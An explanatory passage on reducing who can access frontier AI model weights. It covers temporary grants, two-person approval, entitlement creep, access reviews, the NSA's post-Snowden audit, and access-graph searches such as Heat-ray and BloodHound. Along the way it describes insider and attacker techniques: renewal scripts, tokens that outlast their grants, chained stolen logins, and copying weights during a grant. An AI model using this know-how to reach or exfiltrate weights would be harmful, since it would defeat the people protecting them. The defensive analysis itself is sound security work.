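| Automatic approvals | The share of requests that succeed without a person's decision |
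| Renewal rate | The share of grants that start within a day of the end of the same person's previous grant |
| Emergency uses | The number of times someone got in without approval through the emergency route |

The team should merge overlapping grants before adding up the hours, because an engineer who holds three grants during the same hour has only one hour of access. According to Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, one person can have up to ten open grants and pending requests under a single set of rules. The team should also save the grant data, because Google's product deletes its own record of a grant 30 days after the grant ends, although separate audit logs last longer.

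### Forty engineers and sixty grants

Suppose the invented company has 40 engineers with standing access. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours, that is 40 × 720 = 28,800 person-hours of access. The company then ends standing access and makes all 40 engineers eligible to request temporary grants instead. Over the next 30 days, they use 60 four-hour grants, or 240 person-hours, which is 1/120 of the earlier total. At first, the system approves every request automatically. Later, the company requires a colleague's approval, except for four engineers who can use the emergency route.

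| | Standing access | Grants with automatic approval | Grants that a colleague approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing holders | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Eligible holders | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Person-hours | 28,800 | 240 | 240 |
| Peak simultaneous holders | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Automatic approvals | None needed | 100% | 0% |
| People who can get in without anyone else's agreement | 40 | 40 | 4 |

The drop in person-hours of access helps even when requests are approved automatically. An engineer who types the wrong command can damage the weight files only during a grant. A thief who steals a login session at a random moment, and cannot make a request with it, has one chance in 120 of finding access switched on. Monitoring also becomes easier. Sixty grants cover at most 240 of the month's 720 hours, so no engineer has access for at least 480 hours. The security team can set an alarm for any attempt by an engineer's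 account to read the weights during those hours. Anthropic also lists a smaller area to monitor as an advantage of its time-limited permissions.

However, automatic approval does not stop an attacker who takes full control of an engineer's account. The attacker can request access, cite a genuine fault report and get in within seconds. A bribed engineer can do the same, so there are still 40 people to target.

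Short grants do not prevent copying either. Cutting each grant from four hours to one would lower the total to 60 person-hours, but an hour is still long enough to download the whole model.

### What a second approver changes

Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve an action, here the engineer who requests it and a colleague. In the invented company, this cuts the number of people who can get in alone from 40 to four. The number of eligible holders and the person-hours stay the same, so a manager who tracked only those two would miss the improvement.

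An attacker who controls one engineer's account can now take over an approver's account too, fool the approver with a convincing request, or wait for a genuine grant. With 60 grants a month among 40 engineers, each engineer gets one every 20 days on average, so an attacker who stays hidden on a laptop for a month will probably be there when one begins. Because the approver was right to approve that grant, only output limits or close monitoring can stop the theft. How much approval hinders theft overall depends on how likely one attack is to compromise both the engineer and the approver.

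The approver also has to be independent. The system should compare staff ID numbers, not accounts, to stop people from approving their own requests. Anyone who can edit the list of approvers or switch off the approval rule can gain access alone, so the figure of four is correct only if nobody at the company can do either by themselves.

In multi-party authorisation, the requester and the approver may use identical computers. Barrett and colleagues consider this a key weakness in large organisations, because an attacker who can break into one centrally managed workstation can probably break into several. They suggest that the person who makes a risky request also confirm it on a locked-down phone. This protects against a widespread takeover of workstations but not against a dishonest employee, so they recommend requiring a colleague's approval as well.

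Approvers can judge a narrow request better than a broad one, because they know what a single command does but have to trust an engineer who asks for four hours of read access. Google sends much of its administrative work through "safe proxies", programs that carry out a fixed set of commands on an engineer's behalf. Harmless commands run immediately, and risky ones need a second person's approval. Google Cloud reports that these programs have largely removed the need for temporary grants. They resemble the restricted interfaces that RAND recommends for weights.

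### How temporary access fails

A company can report no standing holders while its engineers have almost permanent access. Suppose five engineers write a script that renews each person's four-hour grant around the clock. Over a 30-day month they use 900 grants and 3,600 person-hours, 15 times as many hours as the 60 ordinary grants. Every grant expires on time, so the number of standing holders stays at zero. If six of the 60 ordinary grants were renewals, the script raises the renewal rate from 10% to about 94%, which makes the script easy to spot.

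A very long just-in-time grant, such as one lasting 90 days, amounts to standing access even if it is never renewed, so a company should also publish the maximum grant length.

Some engineers renew their grants constantly because their work requires it. Blocking them would push them towards keeping private copies of the weights, so it is better to find out what they do with the access and build a restricted tool for it. Google, for example, manually audits every grant for its most sensitive production roles, partly to learn which tools to improve so that people need fewer grants.

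Requiring approval is not a safeguard if approvers always agree. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers report a request to the security team afterwards, or having someone independent check some approvals. The number of requests also matters. The 60 ordinary grants require two decisions a day, which a conscientious approver can consider properly, but the script would add another 30.

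If approvers never refuse a request, they may be careless, or all the requests may have been reasonable. The company can check by having its security team submit unjustified requests, such as ten that cite closed fault reports. If approvers accept nine of them, the second approval adds very little.

Credentials can also outlast the grant. Suppose an engineer obtains a 12-hour token in the last minute of a four-hour grant. If the storage system checks only the token, she has access for nearly 16 hours in total. If all 60 grants ended this way, the true total would be about 960 person-hours, four times the reported figure. Anthropic's hourly login for privileged cloud identities would reduce this kind of excess. Expiry can fail in other ways too. Google's product adds a permission to a list and later removes it, and the removal takes time to spread through the system. Google Cloud warns that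 the product may not work as expected if another program changes those permissions.

Copying the weights is the most serious failure, because a copy remains accessible after the grant expires. Suppose that on the tenth day of a 30-day month an engineer uses her grant to save the weights to a research server that 25 people can read. Over the remaining 20 days, those people have 12,000 person-hours of access to the copy, 50 times the total in the company's report. The company can prevent this by letting engineers read weights only on machines that cannot save them elsewhere. If it doesn't, it should check how much data left during each session and search for new copies afterwards.

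### Grants for software and AI agents

Service accounts and AI agents can use temporary grants too. Google's product lets them request a permission when a task needs it instead of holding it all the time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for this approach because an agent does not know in advance which tools and files a task will require, so a company that sets its permissions beforehand tends to make them too broad. The paper recommends that the system decide on each action separately, after checking what the agent is trying to do, when, and on whose behalf.

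With just-in-time grants, an agent needs one credential before it can request another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* solves this with a credential that proves the agent's identity but carries no authority to act. Someone who stole that credential could not open the weights with it directly, but might be able to request access in the agent's name. A harder problem is that there is no widely adopted way to express the purpose a person approved in a form other systems can enforce. A storage system can check that an agent may read a file, but has no standard way to check that reading the file serves the task.

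Agents that work under an engineer's credentials share her grant. If she runs 20 of them during a four-hour grant, they have 80 agent-hours of access while the records show four person-hours. A company that allows this should report both figures.

Software can also approve requests. Google's product accepts service accounts and AI agents as approvers, for example to check a request against the company's work-tracking system. This catches requests with no valid reason, but an attacker who controls an engineer's account may be able to create one, so it is safer to count these approvals as automatic.

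### What developers and RAND have published

Anthropic's two-party control, described in its 2025 report on Level 3 protections, follows the procedure closely. A second person has to authorise access at the time of the request, and the permission lasts for "a limited period", which Anthropic does not specify. The report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to the company's controls among its continuing work. Exceptions can easily add more hours of access than the grants do. At the invented company, one engineer with a standing exception would add 720 person-hours a month, three times as many as all 60 grants.

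OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager, which sent each access request to approvers named in a policy. Access to storage containing model weights needed approval from several people and expired after a set time unless someone renewed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions to staff who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people checked its suggestions. OpenAI also allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate.

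That account is more than two years old, and OpenAI has since published less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges". It did not state how many privileges there were before or after the change, or whether any of them covered weights.

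Google's published account is the most detailed, but it covers the company's production services in general and does not mention model weights. Staff who are eligible for a role request temporary membership, which typically lasts less than a day. For Google's most sensitive production roles, such grants are "exceedingly rare" and made only in emergencies. Shah and colleagues also apply time-limited access to the weights of Google DeepMind's models, but do not give durations.

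RAND's third security level includes multi-party authorisation for sensitive interactions with weights. Several people must also approve each full copy, so the 20 people RAND would allow to make copies are all eligible holders with no standing power to copy. The fifth level adds supervision of everyone's physical access.

These accounts do not give the number of eligible holders at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or their person-hours of access. Of the three companies, only Google gives a duration for its grants, "typically less than a day".

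## How unneeded access accumulates

Entitlement creep is the build-up of access rights that people no longer need. It can increase the number of people who can reach the weights without anyone deciding to give more people access. Companies that use temporary grants have a similar problem, because people who no longer need access can stay on the list of those allowed to request it.

### How permissions outlive their purpose

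The table follows an invented engineer through her first two years at an AI company.

| When | What happened | Permission she gained | Does she still need it after two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First January | She joined the evaluation team | Read the finished versions | No |
| First August | She moved to the product team | Read and copy the fine-tuned versions | Yes |
| First October | She helped on a three-month compression project | Read the final file | No |
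| Second March | She covered for a colleague during an outage | Copy files between regions, as an exception | No |
| Second June | An administrator added the product group to the research group | Read the research copies | No |

Four of these permissions made sense when she received them, and she got the fifth through a change that did not mention her. She now needs only one, but a thief who took over her account would get all five.

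Administrators grant permissions quickly because people are waiting for them. Unused permissions often stay in place because nobody complains about them and removing them is risky for the reviewer. According to *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger et al., 2024), colleagues soon notice if a reviewer removes a permission by mistake, and the reviewer takes the blame alone. If the reviewer keeps one by mistake, nobody notices at first, and everyone who approved it earlier shares the blame.

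Large banks have long had this problem. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a 2007 paper by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, draws on repeated visits to retail and investment banks, including three weeks with one investment bank's security group. Departments commonly set up newcomers by copying the permissions of whichever colleague had the most, so one person's leftover access spread to others. Many employees reported to several managers for different projects, and it was often unclear who should approve or end their access. IT staff joked that they could trace a person's career from their permissions. People also told the researchers of cases in which 50–90% of those with access to a data store had kept access to information they no longer needed. The researchers did not measure this, so the range is only an indication.

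Old permissions can also become dangerous when combined with new ones. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of a clerk who keeps the power to write cheques after a promotion so that he can help at busy times. If his new job lets him edit and delete the records of cheques, he can steal money and hide it. Similarly, an engineer who can still copy weights after moving to the team that runs the access logs could steal the weights and hide the theft.

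### A simple model of the build-up

Suppose a company grants *a* permissions to its weights each month and removes a fraction *r* of the existing ones. If *N* people hold one permission each, the number of holders changes by *a* − *rN* each month. It stops growing at *N* = *a*/*r*, when removals equal grants.

With six grants a month, the total settles at 6/0.02 = 300 holders if the company removes 2% a month, and at 6/0.10 = 60 if it removes 10%. The difference takes years to appear. This is how the count grows if nobody has access at the start:

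| Time since the first grant | Holders with 2% removal | Holders with 10% removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65 | 43 |
| 2 years | 115 | 55 |
| 5 years | 211 | 60 |
| Eventually | 300 | 60 |

A manager who compared the two companies after one year might see little reason to worry. A company can easily reach the 2% monthly rate without trying to remove permissions. That rate amounts to about 21% a year, so a company where a fifth of the staff leave each year roughly matches it just by closing leavers' accounts.

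A permission lasts 1/*r* months on average, which is 50 months at 2% and 10 months at 10%. If the work that justifies each grant lasts six months on average, only 36 people (6 grants a month × 6 months) need access at any one time. At least 264 of the 300 holders at the first company therefore have access they don't need, as do at least 24 of the 60 at the second.

In this model, a single purge has only a temporary effect. Suppose the first company cuts its 300 holders to 60 but keeps removing only 2% a month. It will have 112 holders after a year and 152 after two. If it instead skips the purge and raises its removal rate to 10%, it will have 128 holders after a year and 79 after two. Granting fewer permissions also helps, because halving *a* halves the level at which the total settles.

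Real companies are less regular than this. A growing developer grants more permissions each year, so its total may never level off. The removal rate also varies between permissions, because staff find it easier to remove a recent grant whose purpose they remember than an old one that a forgotten program may depend on.

### Four measures of creep

Suppose an invented company has 400 entitlements on its weight copies. Four measures would show whether unneeded ones are building up:

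| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Unused share | Entitlements that nobody has used for 90 days, divided by all entitlements at least 90 days old | 108 of 360, or 30% |
| Removal time | Days from a transfer or departure to the removal of the old access | Median of 1 day for departures and 40 for transfers |
| Net monthly growth | Entitlements granted minus entitlements removed | 14 − 8 = 6 |
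| Share revoked | Entitlements revoked at a review, divided by entitlements reviewed | 20 of 400, or 5% |

The unused share excludes entitlements less than 90 days old because their holders have not had the full period to use them. It depends on access logs, which usually record who opened a file but may not record which permission let them in. If an engineer can read a file through both a group and a grant in her own name, both permissions may appear to be in use each time she opens it.

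The length of the inactivity period also matters. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes software that can recommend removing people who have not signed in for 30 days. For weights, that would flag an engineer who reads the files once a quarter to prepare a release, while a 90-day period usually would not. The software can also flag people whose access differs from their peers', but this works badly in a department that sets up newcomers by copying a colleague's access, since they all have the same unneeded access.

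Groll (2025), in a doctoral thesis on access rules, distinguishes three ways to find excess permissions: people can review them, software can compare them with access logs, or software can use the history of changes, such as an employee's move to another department. The change history also gives the date from which to measure how long removal takes. The security team should include cases that are still open in that measurement. If a company removes the old access within two weeks for six of ten transfers and never removes it for the other four, the average for the six finished cases will be two weeks or less, even though four employees still have their old access.

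Net monthly growth is most useful when reported with the number of grants and removals. The invented company granted 14 entitlements in a month and removed eight of its 400, or 2%. If it kept granting 14 a month and removing 2%, the total would level off at 14/0.02 = 700, so net growth of only six a month can lead to a large increase.

### Why a review that revokes nothing is ambiguous

In an access review, managers or system owners go through a list of permissions and decide which to keep. If they revoke nothing, the company may have removed every unneeded permission already, or the reviewers may have approved the list without reading it. If they revoke 40% of the permissions, they are probably paying attention, but the company has done a poor job of removing unneeded access since the previous review.

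The share of entitlements that go unused helps to separate these cases. If nobody has used 30% of the entitlements for 90 days and the reviewers keep all of them, someone should ask why. The company can also test reviewers by planting permissions that nobody needs, much as it can test approvers with unjustified requests. The planted permissions should cover only dummy files so that they add no risk. Suppose reviewers catch seven of ten planted permissions and revoke 20 real ones. If the planted permissions were about as easy to spot as the real ones, there were 20/0.7 ≈ 29 unneeded real permissions, and about nine remain.

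Baumer and colleagues asked ten experienced specialists in access management to estimate what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. They contrast this with a real review, reported by Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, in which the reviewers revoked only 1.2%. If both figures held for the same company, its reviewers would be catching about one unneeded permission in 19. But the first figure is the opinion of ten people, six of them consultants, and the second comes from a single case. The comparison supports the claim that reviewers revoke too few permissions, but it doesn't show how many they miss.

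Groll and colleagues try to judge reviewers' decisions afterwards, using a method from crowd labelling, in which many people tag the same items and a researcher works out which tags to trust.

### Experiments with reviewers

To test reviewers against known answers, Baumer and colleagues recruited 102 students in Germany, most of them in business informatics or IT security. Each student played the manager of a fictional marketing department with three teams, received a page explaining what each team did, and decided which of 160 permissions to keep. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a careful reader could identify them from the page.

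The researchers also tested whether a preselected answer would change the decisions. They divided the students into three groups of 34. The software preselected "keep" for one group, "revoke" for another and nothing for the third.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Average number revoked, out of 160 | Share of the remaining permissions that were excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% |
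| Keep | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% |
| Revoke | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% |

All but three of the students improved the permissions. Judging by the averages, they removed about three-quarters of the excessive ones, but also about nine of the 80 that people needed. The list was short, the information was clear and the students didn't risk annoying a real colleague, so reviewers at work will probably miss more than a quarter of the excess.

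The group with "revoke" preselected revoked the most, but its decisions were no more accurate, because it also removed more permissions that people needed. A company that tracked only the share revoked would have preferred this group's results. Correct preselected answers also helped less than one might expect. Where the preselected answer was correct, 17.8% of the remaining permissions were still excessive, compared with 23.8% where it was wrong.

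Time spent did not predict accuracy across all the students, but finishing very quickly was a warning sign. The six who finished within six minutes averaged 77.1% on a measure that penalises both missing and excessive permissions, while leaving every permission untouched would have scored 87.2%. The students judged their own accuracy fairly well, so the researchers suggest asking reviewers how well they think they did, although a manager whose employer is checking on him has more reason than a student to exaggerate.

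The study's participants were students with no stake in the department, so they may have behaved differently than its real manager would. Half of the permissions in the study were excessive, which is unlikely in a real company. Two of the four researchers worked for the company that sells the review software used in the study, although they published their data and reported that preselected answers did not improve accuracy.

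An earlier experiment with a different design had a similar result, suggesting that better software saves reviewers time more reliably than it improves their decisions. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews and found that they struggled with scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. They then built an interface that shows a reviewer more about the user's job and past access, and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants. The interface made reviews more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

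### A bank's review that removed a lot

Sinclair and colleagues watched the investment bank finish a review of the applications covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts. The review cut most employees' active entitlements by 30–50%, compared with 1.2% in the case that Baumer and colleagues cite.

The bank first asked employees to give up any access they did not need, then asked their managers to check. In the first step, employees gave up 15% of their access to whole applications, more than the security staff had expected. Staff said people "just didn't want to worry about" applications they never used. Employees also knew that their managers would look at the list next.

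Some people gave up access they needed, because the descriptions were unclear or because one application had a hidden dependency on another. The organisation also changed faster than anyone could review it. One group of 3,000 people had 1,000 structural changes within a few months, so the reviewers worked from a snapshot of the permissions that they updated only a few times. The security team could not say how far the risk had fallen, because removing twice as many entitlements from one person as from another did not necessarily reduce the risk twice as much.

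An AI developer could apply the bank's method more easily to its weights than to everything it owns. Baumer and colleagues describe large organisations with hundreds of reviewers and more than 100,000 permissions. If a hundred people have access to the weights, someone can ask each of them what they last used it for. If asked, the engineer in the first table could probably give up four permissions in a few minutes. The company would still need a quick way to restore access given up by mistake.

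### How often rules require a review

Rules on access reviews differ in how much they leave to the company. NIST's SP 800-53 lets each organisation choose how often to review access. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires a review of all user accounts and their privileges at least every six months, the same interval as in the EU code for unreleased weights. For accounts that software uses, PCI DSS has the company set the interval through its own risk analysis. It also requires companies to remove or disable user accounts that have been inactive for 90 days.

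Baumer and colleagues report that several other rules, including Sarbanes-Oxley, the US health privacy law HIPAA and German banking rules, require periodic reviews, usually once a year. Some companies review quarterly anyway, in case too few managers take part in one round to satisfy the auditors. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, suggests setting the interval by risk, with quarterly reviews for high-risk access to transactions. The software company GitLab reviews entitlements and departed users' access separately, according to its *Access Review Procedure*, and encourages owners of its less critical systems to check departed users' access at least once a year.

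The interval between reviews matters less than whether reviewers notice unneeded permissions. If a permission becomes unneeded at a random time, the next review is half an interval away on average, and each review that misses the permission adds a whole interval. If reviewers catch three in four unneeded permissions at each review, the average number of reviews that miss a given one is one-third. If they catch one in 20, the average is 19.

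| Time between reviews | Average life of an unneeded permission if reviewers catch 3 in 4 | If they catch 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 months | Almost 5 years |
| 6 months | 5 months | Almost 10 years |
| 12 months | 10 months | Almost 20 years |

A yearly review by attentive reviewers therefore works better than a quarterly one by careless reviewers. The real difference may be larger, because the calculation treats each review as an independent chance to catch the mistake, while a reviewer who approved a permission last time will often approve it again. Even with attentive reviewers, unneeded access stays in place for months, so a company should remove access on the day someone changes jobs or leaves and use reviews to catch what it missed.

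### The NSA's attempt to cut privileged users

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to reduce its number of privileged users after Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013. Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency responded with 40 security initiatives, called Secure the Net, and in June 2015 told two congressional committees that it had completed 34 of them.

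Congress asked for an independent check, which the Department of Defense Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors worked from January to July 2016, visited four sites and examined seven initiatives on privileged access. They found that the NSA had effectively carried out two, partly carried out two more and failed on three. The totals are redacted in the released report, so only the direction of each change is public.

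Before the leaks, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access across the agency. In June 2013 it reported a number to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials told the auditors that the number came from a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. The NSA's deputy chief information officer said the agency then "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from some users, who had to apply by email, with a justification, to get it back. They applied between July and September 2013. The remaining privileged users did not have to reapply.

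NSA records listed the initiative to reduce privileged users as complete in July 2013, while people were still re-applying. The auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users there were before and after the purge and how many had lost access. The agency could not document any of these numbers, so the auditors used statistics in emails from March 2014 onwards. They concluded that re-application had given the NSA its first real baseline. The agency should have reduced the number from there, but it reported the baseline itself as a reduction. The number of privileged users rose steadily from the start of re-enrolment to May 2016, where the timeline ends.

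The same thing happened with data transfer agents, the staff the NSA authorises to move data on removable media such as thumb drives. The agency had also kept that list by hand, in a file that became corrupted in the months before the leaks. In January 2014 everyone who wanted the authority had to apply for it. Officials declared a reduction by comparing the number of applications with an earlier estimate that they admitted was unsubstantiated, and they recorded the work as complete in March. The number of approved agents then rose over the following year. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the exercise had been meant to identify and vet these people, not to reduce their number, although the initiative's title described it as a reduction.

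The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy that included a way to measure progress. In some cases, officials said, staff wrote the internal report on an initiative only after declaring it complete. The NSA did better with a narrower group, its system administrators. The auditors accepted that it had counted them, sorted them into tiers and removed privileged access from people who did not need it. Motherboard criticised the auditors for showing little curiosity about how both lists became unusable at such a moment, and suggested that the agency or a foreign adversary might have had an interest in obscuring them. It thought the NSA's later handling of the numbers pointed towards the agency, but that evidence is only circumstantial.

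In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and argued that its access needs change daily with world events. It asked the auditors to soften a sentence about its preference for action over planning, explaining that urgency had led it to take a "tactical and reactionary" approach. It also objected to any suggestion that it could eliminate the insider threat. The auditors accepted the urgency and agreed that some insider risk would always remain, but kept their wording because they thought the agency could have done more. The NSA agreed with all the recommendations, although the auditors found that it had not specified how it would make approvers follow a consistent process.

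An agency's needs can change in ways that justify giving more people privileged access, and the published report does not show how much of the increase was entitlement creep. The NSA's handling of the numbers is harder to defend, because the agency could not show that its count of privileged users had ever fallen. The auditors wanted it to compare that count with its mission needs periodically, which would have distinguished real growth in need from access people no longer needed.

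An AI developer that plans a similar purge can avoid the NSA's difficulty by saving two dated lists of everyone with access and the reason for each permission, one before it removes anyone and one after people have re-applied. It should keep both in a system that records changes to them. The lists need names as well as totals, because the total could be 60 both before and after the purge even if 20 people left the list and 20 joined it.

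After the report became public in 2017, the NSA told FCW's *Watchdog* that it runs one of the most complicated IT environments in the world and had continued to improve its internal security. When Motherboard asked specifically about the agency's inability to track privileged users, the NSA referred it to the same statement.

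## Access on paper and effective access

An access review covers only the permissions reviewers can see on a list. Access on paper is the set of principals named in the permission lists for the weights. Effective access is the set of principals who can reach the weights through any chain of permissions they hold or can obtain, including administrators who could add themselves to the read list. Each chain from a principal to a copy of the weights is an access path.

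A security team can manually add to its headcount the people who act as a service account or control a host. But one access path may run through a laptop, a code repository and a cloud account that three different teams manage, so no team sees the whole path. The company needs a map of these connections and a systematic search to find every path.

### Comparing the two sets

The simplest comparison divides the number of people with effective access by the number with access on paper. If the lists name 40 people and 78 can reach the weights, the ratio is 78/40 = 1.95.

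A company can have a ratio of 1 even if its list is wrong. If a network rule blocks ten of the 40 named people, and ten unnamed people can get in through an administrator's role, the ratio is exactly 1 but the list is wrong about 20 people. A company with a ratio of 1.95 could also bring it down to 1 by adding the other 38 people to the list, which would make the list accurate without making the weights safer. At a company that has ended standing access, the ratio can't be calculated between grants because the read list is empty. Such a company should count its eligible holders as access on paper.

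The team should therefore report the two totals next to the ratio and keep the names of everyone who is in only one set.

### The access graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a collection of points called nodes, joined by links. In an access graph, the nodes are people, groups, accounts, programs, hosts and weight copies. Each link runs in one direction and has one of three meanings:

| Link | Examples |
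|---|---|
| Can act as | A person and her own account; an account and a group it belongs to; an employee and an AI agent that takes his instructions |
| Can change | An identity administrator and the membership of a group; an engineer and the code that a service account runs |
| Can read | A group and the weight files; a host and the copy in its memory |

An access path is a series of these links. For example, an identity administrator can change the training group, and the training group can read the final weight file, so the administrator has a two-link path to the file. Neither link looks alarming to the team that manages it.

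The data come from the systems the team already used for the headcount, plus the code repository's approval rules and the list of people who can log in to each host. Collecting the data is usually harder than searching them.

### Searching backwards from the weights

The search starts at the weight copies and works back towards people:

1. Put every weight copy on a list of nodes to examine.
2. Take a node off the list and find every link that leads to it.
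3. Add the node at the other end of each of those links to the list, unless the search has already reached it. Record which link led there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.
5. Count the people among the nodes examined. They have effective access.

The search examines each node and follows each link only once, so an ordinary computer can handle millions of links. Groups that contain each other do not cause an endless loop, because step 3 skips anything the search has already reached. The record from step 3 lets the team print the path for each person it finds, which the team will need when people ask why they are in the results.

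A search could instead start from each employee and work forwards. This gives the same answer, but a company with 5,000 employees would need 5,000 searches, most of which would never reach the weights.

### Links that need two people

If a change to a program needs a colleague's approval, an engineer cannot follow the link from her account to that program without a second engineer. The main search should stop at such a link. The team then searches backwards from every account that may write or approve changes, and counts how many different people's accounts each person can act as. Anyone who can act as two people can make and approve the change alone, so the main search continues past the link for them.

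This extra step matters because an identity administrator who can reset passwords can act as any engineer at the company. A two-person rule on the code does not stop him, since he can give both approvals himself.

A similar method works for encrypted backups, where a reader needs both the file and the key. The team searches backwards from the file and from the key, then counts the people who appear in both results.

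### An invented case with 40 names on the list

Suppose an invented company, separate from the one with a headcount of 92, has 40 people on the read list for its weights. The search finds four other routes:

- Six identity administrators can add anyone to the group that reads the weights.
- Nine cloud administrators can change the permissions on the storage.
- Twelve on-call engineers can open a command line on hosts that have the weights loaded.
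- Twenty-five engineers can change the deployment code, which runs under an account that reads the weights. Each change needs one approval, but the system lets an engineer approve her own.

The five routes have 92 entries between them. Fourteen people appear on two routes each, so the entries come to 78 distinct people.

| Route | People on it | People not found on a route above | People with no other route |
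|---|---|---|---|
| Read list | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Identity administration | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Cloud administration | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| On-call access to hosts | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Deployment code | 25 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 92 | 78 | 64 |

The company then requires a second person to approve each change to the deployment code. The 19 engineers who had only the code route can no longer reach the weights alone, but the other six still can by other routes. Effective access falls from 78 people to 59 while the read list stays at 40 names, so the ratio falls from 1.95 to about 1.5.

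Any two of the 19 engineers can still get access together, and there are 171 such pairs. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one of their accounts in a year, and that these chances are independent. The attacker then has about a 17% chance of getting at least one account and about a 1.5% chance of getting at least two. The real benefit of requiring two people is probably smaller, because one attack may compromise several similar laptops.

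The example also leaves out laptops. Most companies have IT support staff who can install software on employees' computers, and whoever controls a computer can usually act as the person logged in to it. If 20 support staff can do this and none of them was already counted, effective access was 98 people before the change and 79 after it. The second approval does not stop them, because each can act as two engineers.

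### Which links to cut

The last column of the table shows how many people would lose access if the company closed each route on its own. Closing the code route would remove the most people, 19, because they have no other route. Closing on-call access would remove only six. Closing both would remove 27 people instead of 25, because two engineers have both routes and would keep their access if only one were closed. The team therefore has to test combinations of closures.

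The column also shows how a company can shorten its read list without reducing effective access. Twelve of the 40 people on the list have another route to the weights. If a reviewer removed those 12, access on paper would fall from 40 to 28, effective access would stay at 78, and the ratio would rise to 2.8.

With more routes, the team can use software to choose which links to remove. The team scores each link, giving higher scores to links people need for their work, and the program finds the set with the lowest total score whose removal separates the weights from everyone who should not have access. This is the minimum cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Links that need two people make the exact problem much harder, but a developer with a few dozen links close to its weights can often try the plausible combinations.

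The company can remove a link without taking away someone's job by adding an independent approval, as it did for the code, or by letting on-call engineers restart hosts without a command line.

### Heat-ray and chains of stolen logins

Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) tested this kind of analysis on a real organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. *Heat-ray* addresses what they named the identity snowball attack. In this attack, an intruder who controls one computer uses the logins of the people signed in there to take over other computers where those people are administrators, then does the same from each of those.

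The researchers built a graph of 351,919 nodes (machines, accounts and security groups) and 4,516,176 links from 8.5 days of records in March 2007. The links represented logins to machines, membership of groups, and administrator rights held by accounts or by groups. They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in, and calculated how far an intruder could spread from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

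The team's program, Heat-ray, looks for a small set of links whose removal would split the graph into two large parts. It shows an administrator 900 proposed changes at a time. The administrator accepts or rejects proposals, and the program learns from the answers which kinds of change would stop people from doing their jobs. After ten rounds, only 41 of 1,000 machines could start a large attack. Of the 9,000 proposals, 1,745 were acceptable, and the work took less than three hours.

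The researchers compared Heat-ray with rules of thumb that used the same amount of an administrator's time, except that the combined rule got twice as many proposals:

| Changes to the graph | Machines, out of 1,000, from which an intruder could reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Take administrator rights from groups that combine many members with many machines | Over 503 |
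| Let powerful accounts log in to only one machine | Over 776 |
| Both of these rules | Over 240 |

The simplest rule, taking rights away from the largest groups, barely worked because only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had administrator rights on any machine. In its first round, Heat-ray found nine excessive group permissions and 69 automated scripts that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. Fixing these cut the number of dangerous starting points by more than half.

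These are calculations on a graph, and the researchers judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators. They also assumed that every login would happen again, which exaggerates the danger. When they instead assumed that no login would recur and that each person's credentials vanished from the machine immediately, the intruder could still reach more than 700 other machines within a day from a typical starting machine. The danger therefore did not depend on the first assumption, although one organisation in 2007 is little evidence of how common it is.

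Heat-ray tries to protect every machine, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops would also be a disaster. An AI developer protecting its weights has fewer targets and can use the simpler minimum cut. The rules of thumb that failed could mislead the developer too, because reviewing the largest groups or the most powerful accounts one by one can miss the combinations that create most of the paths.

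BloodHound, a free tool that security researchers released in 2016, made this kind of graph available to ordinary security teams. It collects group memberships, logins and administrator rights from Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage accounts, and shows the shortest path from any account to the most powerful ones. Later versions also cover Microsoft's cloud identity system. Intruders, including ransomware gangs, also use BloodHound once they have gained access to a network.

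An access graph is sensitive because it shows an attacker how to break in. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail for this reason. A developer should restrict its graph to a small team and closely monitor everyone who can read it.

### Why no program can answer the question for every system

The backward search is guaranteed to finish only because the graph simplifies how permissions work. In a real system, people create accounts, groups and files, and each new one can change what others may do. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether a program could work out, for any such system, who might eventually gain access to what.

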